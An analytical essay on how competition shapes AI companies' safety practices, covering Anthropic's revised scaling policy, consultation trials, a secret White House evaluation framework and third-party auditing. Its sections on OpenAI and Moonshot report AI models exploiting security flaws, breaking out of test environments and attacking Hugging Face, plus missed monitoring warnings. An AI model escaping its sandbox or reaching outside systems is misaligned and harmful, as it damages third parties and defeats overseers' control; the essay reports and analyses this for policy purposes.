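Without a penalty, a company does better by skipping consultation, whatever its rival does. If the rival consults, a company that skips gets 4 instead of 3 because it reaches customers first. If the rival skips, a company that also skips gets 2 instead of 1 because it keeps up. The same is true for the rival, so both skip and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had consulted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

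A penalty of 1.5 for skipping reverses the result. If its rival consults, the company now gets 3 by consulting and 2.5 by skipping. If its rival skips, it gets 1 by consulting and 0.5 by skipping. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if companies that skipped were certain to receive it. If an authority caught only half of them, the average penalty would be 0.75 and both companies would go back to skipping.

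The risk of an accident can act as a penalty even without a regulator. If skipping consultation brought a 10% chance of an accident that cost the company 15, the average loss would also be 1.5. A company that knew this would consult in its own interest. Companies may therefore skip consultation partly because they underestimate how much an accident would cost them.

The game includes only the two companies, so it ignores the harm that a bad release does to other people. It also treats consultation as all or nothing, whereas a real company could hold one short meeting with a few sympathetic professors and call that consultation.

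Probably the most important omission is that companies play this game again and again. Suppose each company consults until the other skips, and after that never consults again. A company that skips gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values a gain in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same gain today, consulting is at least as good when

*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1,

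or when *d* is at least 0.5. With new models every few months, most companies should value the next round at more than half of this one. The arrangement would fail, though, if a company expected its next model to win the race for good, because there would be no later rounds to lose. It would also be harder to maintain among a dozen companies, some of them abroad.

Each company must also be able to see whether the other consulted. A company can't safely make its own caution depend on a rival's if it can't tell how careful the rival is, so secrecy about past decisions makes it harder to share future ones.

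### Anthropic's withdrawn guarantee

Many people read Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, as a guarantee that the company would not train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that guarantee. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

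Anthropic describes this in its policy as a collective action problem, using the familiar argument that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind careless ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In the game, a company that expects its rivals to skip would be predicted to reason this way.

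But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the guarantee because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Anthropic had other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, even if it had no competitors. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its strictest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

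The old guarantee was weaker than it looked because, as GovAI points out, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. At first this applied only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. From the second version on, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The main change was to what Anthropic does by default. It used to promise strong future safeguards that it could lower if others were careless. Now it promises weaker ones and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The default matters because, in the game, two companies that consult unless the other skips will both consult, but if they instead skip unless the other consults, both will skip.

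Competition made Anthropic's old promise harder to keep, but the company's leaders still had several ways to respond, so Thomas goes too far in arguing that it left them "no choice". Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and GovAI suggests further promises that would have been fairly easy to keep, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. In November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models even though it had withdrawn its guarantee.

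There is a reasonable case for the change. GovAI notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, the company can acknowledge a high risk and still go ahead, which makes it easier to be honest about the risk but also easier to release a dangerous model. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They still worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

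Anthropic explained its decision in unusual detail but gave outsiders little say in it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The policy requires the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not to get its consent.

Competition has sometimes made companies more careful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first framework, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. That should help cheap safeguards spread, but expensive ones are less likely to because Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up.

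### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures, according to the report, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

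Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff concerns about security practices began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks earlier, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026).

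OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the *Times* that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). KQED reported that after the attack, OpenAI had also written that it needed better monitoring during internal tests. This is close to what the two employees had worried about.

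The executives' reported reply is unusually direct evidence that pressure affects safety decisions, because it gives the release date as the reason for not slowing down. It doesn't establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, or show how often executives dismissed warnings. If they received 50 warnings in a year and acted on 45, reporters would still hear mostly about the other five, especially one that came before an accident.

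It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from competitors, since investors and customers care about release dates too. 杨 reports that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, saw OpenAI's security as what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems. Thomas likewise attributes OpenAI's decision to shorten pre-release safety testing to competition.

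Google, Meta and Anthropic are in the same race, but according to 杨, OpenAI's systems have had the most incidents that caused concern. Some of the difference may come from how hard each company looks for incidents and how many it reports. If the rest of the difference is real, OpenAI's management must have contributed to it, along with the race.

Companies can improve how they handle warnings without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's policy gives staff more than one person to report a breach to, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, staff can take it to a board member. With a similar channel at OpenAI, the warnings might have reached someone who wasn't responsible for meeting the release date.

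More evidence may emerge in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for the executives' messages.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability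 in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot said it didn't want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the scores fit that aim. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Moonshot's unfiltered version would have beaten that score, but the version it released did not. This is a counterexample to the simple game, since Moonshot gave up an advantage without any promise that DeepSeek would do the same.

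Moonshot gave up fairly little, however. Its previous model had scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the released model kept about 83% of the improvement that the unfiltered version would have made. The released model also did very well at coding, which many more customers want. It scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

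Moonshot had political reasons to be careful too. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and its previous model had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment. About a week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. That proposal probably came too late to affect the training data, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance, but the company must have known that governments were worried about AI-powered hacking.

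Moonshot published its reasoning and the scores, but it made the decision alone. Consulting people beforehand is especially important with open weights, because a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

### Did companies have to report their accidents?

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, according to Mascellino. These disclosures seem to be evidence against the idea that companies hide whatever embarrasses them, though the evidence is weaker if the law required the companies to disclose the accidents or if someone else would have revealed them anyway.

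State AI law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California requires only certain kinds of critical safety incidents to be reported, and the state said the attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to report the attack. It notes that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death, and that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

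The federal government had not filled the gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the companies that had helped with it were relying largely on memory.

OpenAI's disclosure was therefore probably voluntary under the AI laws, but the company had less choice in practice. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own.

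Suppose disclosing an accident costs a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $400 million if the truth comes out and nothing if it doesn't. Disclosure is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 25%. That chance is probably high when a model breaks into another company's computers, but much lower when an executive dismisses an email. This may be why OpenAI told the public about the attack itself, but the public learned of the two employees' warnings from a newspaper.

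OpenAI also voluntarily let outside investigators examine the attack. But according to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to consider whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. So they could help explain how the models had behaved, but they couldn't assess whether managers should have stopped the tests.

Disclosure has not protected OpenAI from legal trouble. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, then subpoenaed the company and later sued it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from around the same time suggesting that the FTC was likely to step up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Other companies may conclude that they should disclose less. Legislators could counter this by punishing concealment more severely than the accident. In the example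 above, raising the cost of failed concealment to $800 million would make disclosure worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was above 12.5%.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has already disclosed its accidents has little to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same. Ziosi also expects that California will need fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. To capture accidents like this year's, the reporting duty would have to cover what models do during tests, even when nobody gets hurt.

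## Whether companies should consult outsiders before setting standards

A company that won't share its decision about a finished model can still ask for advice when it writes the rule behind that decision. It could ask biologists which laboratory steps most novices fail before it sets a threshold for help with viruses. It could also consult obstetricians and pregnant women before deciding how a chatbot should describe weak evidence about taking a painkiller during pregnancy.

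Supporters of prior consultation want developers to routinely seek the views of scientific institutions, policymakers and civil society, meaning charities, unions, patients' groups and other organisations outside government and business. Those consulted cannot veto the developer's decision.

### Why ask before the standard is final

The simplest reason to consult outsiders is that they know things the company doesn't. Its staff know the model, but a standard also depends on facts about the people who will use the model and those it might hurt. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue that those who suffer most from a harm are well placed to recognise it, and that what counts as toxic or biased language depends partly on context. Engineers might never think to check whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to someone who describes symptoms in a second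 language.

People also have a claim to be heard even if they can't tell the company anything new. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. People may accept a rule they dislike if the procedure for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. OpenAI accepts at least part of this, and begins *Collective alignment* (2025) by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

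Early advice is also cheaper to act on than late criticism. Suppose a consultation costs $2 million, including staff time and a short delay. A fault in the standard would cost $1 million to correct before training, but $21 million afterwards, because the company would have to retrain the model. Finding the fault early would save $20 million, so the consultation pays for itself if it has more than a 10% chance of doing so. The advantage may be larger in practice, because a company that has defended a rule in public will be reluctant to admit that the rule was wrong.

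These reasons support different kinds of consultation. A company that only wants knowledge can hire a few experts under confidentiality agreements, but this does nothing to meet the public's claim to a hearing. A company that surveys the public meets that claim but won't learn which step in growing a virus is hardest. Inviting comments after a release could serve both purposes, but by then changes are hard to make.

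### What each group can and cannot contribute

Scientific institutions can explain how strong the evidence is, which tests measure what they are meant to, and how often those tests fail. For example, a medical society could tell a company why a sibling study of acetaminophen in pregnancy deserves more weight than one that compares unrelated children. But scientists can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A virologist who estimates that a model doubles a novice's chance of success has no special authority to decide whether the company should release it.

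Policymakers know what the law requires and how they might change it. Some also have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which no company could collect itself. Elected officials can claim to speak for the public more convincingly than a company can, and only they can make a rule binding on its competitors. But policymakers have a stake in what a model says about their policies, and few have the staff to judge a technical test.

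Civil society groups are most useful for spotting harms that nobody else is paid to notice. A fair-housing group may recognise a discriminatory answer that looks harmless to an engineer, and a union of voice actors will think about cloned voices earlier than a biosecurity expert would. These groups also have less reason than a commercial partner to soften their criticism. But they can't claim to represent everyone, and a small charity may not have time to read a 200-page risk report.

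On many questions, a company needs more than one of these groups. Suppose it is deciding how sure a chatbot must be before answering a medical question. Scientists can help estimate how often the chatbot is right, and patients can help judge how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The company would learn much less if it asked each group the other's question.

### The objections

A company can consult once on a standard that covers several models, which limits the delay consultation causes when developers release new models every few months. Six weeks of consultation on a safety framework that then governs four releases adds at most ten and a half days per release, and less if the work goes on while a model is in training. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a way around its filters, a company should fix the problem immediately. It could then adopt an interim rule that expires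 after two months unless it consults people about a permanent one.

Experts also disagree, so asking more of them may leave the company less certain. This matters only when the disagreement would change the decision. In the earlier example of 20 attempts a year to build a weapon, each with a 1% chance of success, a company that tolerated one success in a thousand years had to stop 99.5% of attempts. If some biologists put the chance at 5%, it would have to stop 99.9%. Safeguards that stop 99.95% meet both requirements, but a company whose safeguards stop 99.7% would meet only the first, and it is better off learning that before the release.

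Critics also point out that organised groups often speak for few people, but this matters only if the company treats a group's opinion as a vote. A serious flaw in a test is just as serious if only a charity with 300 members has noticed it. To learn how common an opinion is, a company should survey a random sample rather than count emails, because 100,000 identical emails are mostly evidence of an effective campaign. A sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the right figure.

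Governments may use a consultation to press for answers they like, and the purchasing order on "woke AI" suggests that the current administration would be tempted to do so. But officials can apply pressure without being consulted, and a company that accepts their advice only in writing and publishes it makes that pressure easier to see. A secret consultation lacks this protection, and publication may not be enough to protect a company that depends on the government for contracts or export licences.

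The hardest objection to answer is that companies may consult people and change nothing. A company could then claim public support for a rule it had already chosen, and critics who took part would find it harder to complain. Several trials provide some evidence on whether this happens.

### The public's constitution

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles to shape a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked ordinary Americans to write such a list.

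Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

The researchers then made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. They narrowed the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas that a constitution couldn't put into practice, such as having the AI report crimes.

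To choose among these, they divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The larger group contained nearly two-thirds of the people. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 too. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

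*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring mostly prevents the larger of the two groups from outvoting the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one supported a statement, it would score only 0.285 and fail, even though about 72% of all participants agreed with it. The scoring gives much less protection to a minority spread across both groups. If a rule hurt 3% of the people in each group and everyone else supported it, it would score 0.94.

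Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution written by the public and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively in cases where the other model refused to answer.

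Those results show that public input need not make a model worse. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, so the results don't show that it did what the public wanted. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one of the trial's 95 ideas, a principle on respect for disability rights, which it chose itself. The public and the company agreed on more than that, since Anthropic had found that their two constitutions overlapped by about half. But that principle is probably close to all that Anthropic changed because it had consulted the public. The company's staff then wrote most of the 2026 constitution, with advice from outside reviewers.

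### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to design experiments in democratic input, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. It said the results would not be binding. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that many of the teams had found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. It then set up a team to collect public input on its models.

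In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'.

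The Spec's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement between pairs of responses, a random ranking would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty and on expressing uncertainty. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. The model's rankings may therefore have matched participants' rankings partly because it could predict what people like, regardless of what the Spec required.

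OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered product changes already under way, safety policy, and dangers that a single conversation wouldn't reveal. They were right to consider those dangers, because a participant might see nothing wrong with one persuasive political message but object to a system that sends a million of them.

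Still, OpenAI was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so outsiders had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The number of adopted changes would be a poor measure of the public's influence, because OpenAI picked the questions, interpreted the answers and judged the proposals.

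Meta had tried a slower method in 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups and questioned experts. They answered a survey before and after, so the organisers could see which opinions held up after discussion. This addresses a fault OpenAI admits in its own survey, where participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. But Meta also chose the subject and kept the final decision.

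All these trials concerned how a chatbot should behave. None covered how much risk of an engineered pandemic a company may accept, although safety frameworks are particularly weak on that question and companies have no special right to answer it.

### The framework only companies saw

Governments can consult selectively too. In late April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for government oversight of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump signed the resulting executive order on 2 June. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

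The original draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies pushed for 14, according to CGTN (2026). The Next Web adds that the review was at first mandatory. The final order was much closer to the companies' position than the draft was, though they didn't get everything they asked for.

The order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework with the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Axios later learned that companies had sent back "red lines". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the large developers had not seen details of the finished framework before officials presented it on 4 August. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text.

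Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials didn't let them scan or photograph the framework document, and nobody else got to see it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) found that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

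According to details leaked to Axios by people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and one person summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who favours open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the meeting, but that doesn't show that he won the exclusion. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell which changes the companies requested, which ones officials accepted, or why.

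On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. The coalition argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. It added that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules, but accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

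There is a reasonable case for some secrecy because, as The Next Web points out, a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. But the order already classifies the method for testing models' hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model is covered. Axios says the framework covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property, and which "trusted partners" get early access. Publishing the rules on how a company takes part, who makes the decisions and how long they have would help a foreign hacker very little.

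Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration had disclosed neither the participating companies nor the legal basis of the process. In mid-September the government sent the group 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

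The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records, which include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release.

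The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, citing an exemption that protects only properly classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended the secrecy by telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government also cited an exemption for internal communications, although it had already shown the text to a group of companies. A judge may want both points explained. As of 6 November, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

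The companies that commented did nothing wrong, and officials were right to ask them because they know the models. But officials should not have asked almost nobody else and then hidden the result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

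### How to recognise a real consultation

Like AI companies, companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions know the most about the subject and gain the most from lenient rules. A 2026 set of principles for bodies that write corporate climate standards calls for balanced membership, disclosed funding and a traceable response to each comment. These three requirements would also work as tests of how AI standards are set.

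Balanced membership means no single interest can control the result. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, has traditionally limited any one interest to a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Under that limit, AI developers would hold at most four seats on a panel of 12. As far as outsiders can tell, the White House framework fails this test, because the only known commenters on the draft were three developers. The EU's code of practice did much better because independent experts led the drafting.

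Some of the independent members may depend on the companies, so counting seats isn't enough. If four of the other eight people on that panel run laboratories that AI developers pay for, developers may influence eight votes. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know most, so disclosure is a better rule. For example, the paper on the public constitution shows on its first page that Anthropic employed five of the seven researchers who wrote it. Civil society groups should disclose their donors too, because AI companies and their critics both fund advocacy.

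A traceable answer lets a reader see what the company decided about a comment and why. Suppose a biologist writes that a threshold for "people with a science degree" ignores skilled hobbyists. The company could reply that it has changed the wording, or that it has kept it because hobbyists in its trials did no better than other novices. In that case, the biologist could check the trials. A reply that the company "values all feedback" would not be traceable because it gives neither a decision nor a reason.

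Answering everyone takes relatively little work. At 15 minutes per reply, answering the 1,127 statements in the public constitution trial would take one person about 280 hours, or seven weeks. Replying once to each of the 275 statements that remained after moderation would take under two weeks. A company that receives many AI-written comments could likewise answer each distinct argument once.

Neither company's trial fully passes this test. Anthropic and its partner published their data, so an outsider can trace a statement through the voting into the public's constitution. But they did not publish a reason for each idea that Anthropic left out of Claude. OpenAI also released its survey data and explained some of its decisions, but participants could not see what happened to their individual rankings.

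The number of suggestions a company adopts is a poor substitute for its answers to them. A company could accept 50 improvements to its wording, reject the only objection to its risk limit, and report that it had adopted 98% of what people proposed. It could also reject most suggestions for good reasons.

Consultation should be tested separately on its timing, because outsiders' answers are of little use once the decision has been made. A company should publish a draft while it can still revise it, specify which parts are open to change, and state what evidence would change its mind. The White House meeting in August would fail this test because officials had already finished the framework.

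Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do better with their planned standards authority by publishing its first standards as drafts, limiting developers to a third of its seats, and responding to the makers of open models who fear exclusion. If they instead settle the standards among themselves and invite comments afterwards, their smaller competitors and the public will have little reason to trust even good standards.

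## Whether outsiders can judge a frontier model

A standard protects people only if somebody can tell whether a model meets it, even if the company chose the standard well and consulted many outsiders. Binding law and supervised self-regulation both depend on someone outside the company making that judgment. Defenders of company self-governance doubt that any outsider knows enough to make it.

### What an assessor needs

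Suppose an outside evaluator must determine whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and whether the developer's filters would prevent this. An evaluator who can only chat with the model, as a customer would, learns something about the filters but needs a version without them to find out what the model can do. To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, the evaluator also has to train the model further, because a little extra training can remove its refusals. Chatting with the model doesn't help the evaluator check the company's monitoring. For that, the company has to share its logs and internal documents and let its staff answer questions.

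Few people have all the skills needed to judge a frontier model. A virologist knows which laboratory steps most novices fail at, but may not know how to get past a filter or whether a company's alarms reach anyone at night. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who are experienced in examining controls and evidence, and argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

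The work also takes time. In the earlier example of a company whose safeguards had to stop 99.5% of attempts to build a weapon, an evaluator might make *n* independent attempts to get past them and fail every time. That would give 95% confidence that the safeguards are good enough only if

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 598 attempts. At two hours each, seven people could just about finish in a month, the longest that the government's voluntary review lasts. If the safeguards had to stop 99.9% of attempts, the evaluator would need 2,995 attempts and about 35 people. Even these figures are optimistic, because real attackers don't try things at random. Once someone posts a trick that works, everyone else can copy it.

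Even with good access and plenty of time, an evaluator is of little use to the public if the contract lets the developer limit the questions or suppress the findings. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had agreed not to consider whether OpenAI had acted appropriately. When a developer disputes a finding, the evaluator must be able to stand by it without losing the job and report it to someone else.

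### The auditor in the 2026 Accord

The 2026 Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess each company's controls. Desai points out in *Fortune* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could therefore agree to examine only a few controls, including some it had helped design, and issue a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole model.

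Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business ties before work begins, published methods and an independent check on the quality of the assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits and would probably gain from these rules. That is a reason for some caution about the proposal, since strict accreditation could exclude university researchers who are very good at breaking models but have never worked for an audit firm. It doesn't weaken the criticism of the Accord, because anyone can check whether the text defines independence.

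On 3 December the six signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That job differs somewhat from the one in the Accord, which is to assess the company's controls. Monitoring a model means watching what it does, whereas assessing controls means checking whether the company would notice and respond if the model did something dangerous.

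The companies have also pledged to hire auditors by the end of the year, but they have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place. An auditor who started on New Year's Day might therefore spend the first month without a standard to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on the last day of the year. Having that deadline is still better than having none, because from January reporters can ask each company who its auditor is.

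### Who chooses the auditor

Companies have long paid for their own financial audits, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, whose accounts proved badly misleading. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The table compares its rules for listed companies with the Accord and with the evaluations that Anthropic proposed in June.

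| | Financial audit | 2026 Accord | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Independent directors on the audit committee | Unspecified | The developer, or the government at random |
| Conflicts of interest | The law bans many kinds of other work for the client | "Independent", with no definition | An agency could act if the evaluator had too great an interest |
| Qualifications | Accountants at a registered firm | None specified | The government could rate evaluators |
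| Who checks the assessor | A public oversight board | Nobody | The agency |
| What the public sees | The auditor's opinion | Nothing required | The evaluator's review |

The Act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years, and it generally bars a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on the firm's audit team in the previous year. AI legislators could copy most of this fairly easily. A ban on auditing controls that the auditor helped design would directly address Desai's example.

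Financial auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards that the company didn't write, which is harder to copy in AI auditing. Someone auditing an AI developer usually has only the developer's own safety framework to go by, and could truthfully report that the company had followed all its rules even if those rules were weak.

The client also still pays the auditor. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the evaluator $5 million on average. A softened report might have a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in damages and lost business, so its average cost is $2 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report. If evaluators were instead assigned at random for a fixed fee,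 the developer couldn't take its business elsewhere, so a harsh report would cost the evaluator nothing, while a softened one would still cost $2 million on average.

Good evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much simpler than repeating a month of work on an AI model.

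Random assignment has drawbacks for AI too. A new evaluator has to spend part of a short review learning how the developer works, and if only three or four firms are competent, choosing among them at random won't make much difference. Developers could also influence an evaluator by offering it other work, so random assignment needs to include a ban on such work. The government would gain some power over the results by deciding which evaluators are eligible, so it should have to publish its ratings of them and the reasons for those ratings.

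### What government testers can do now

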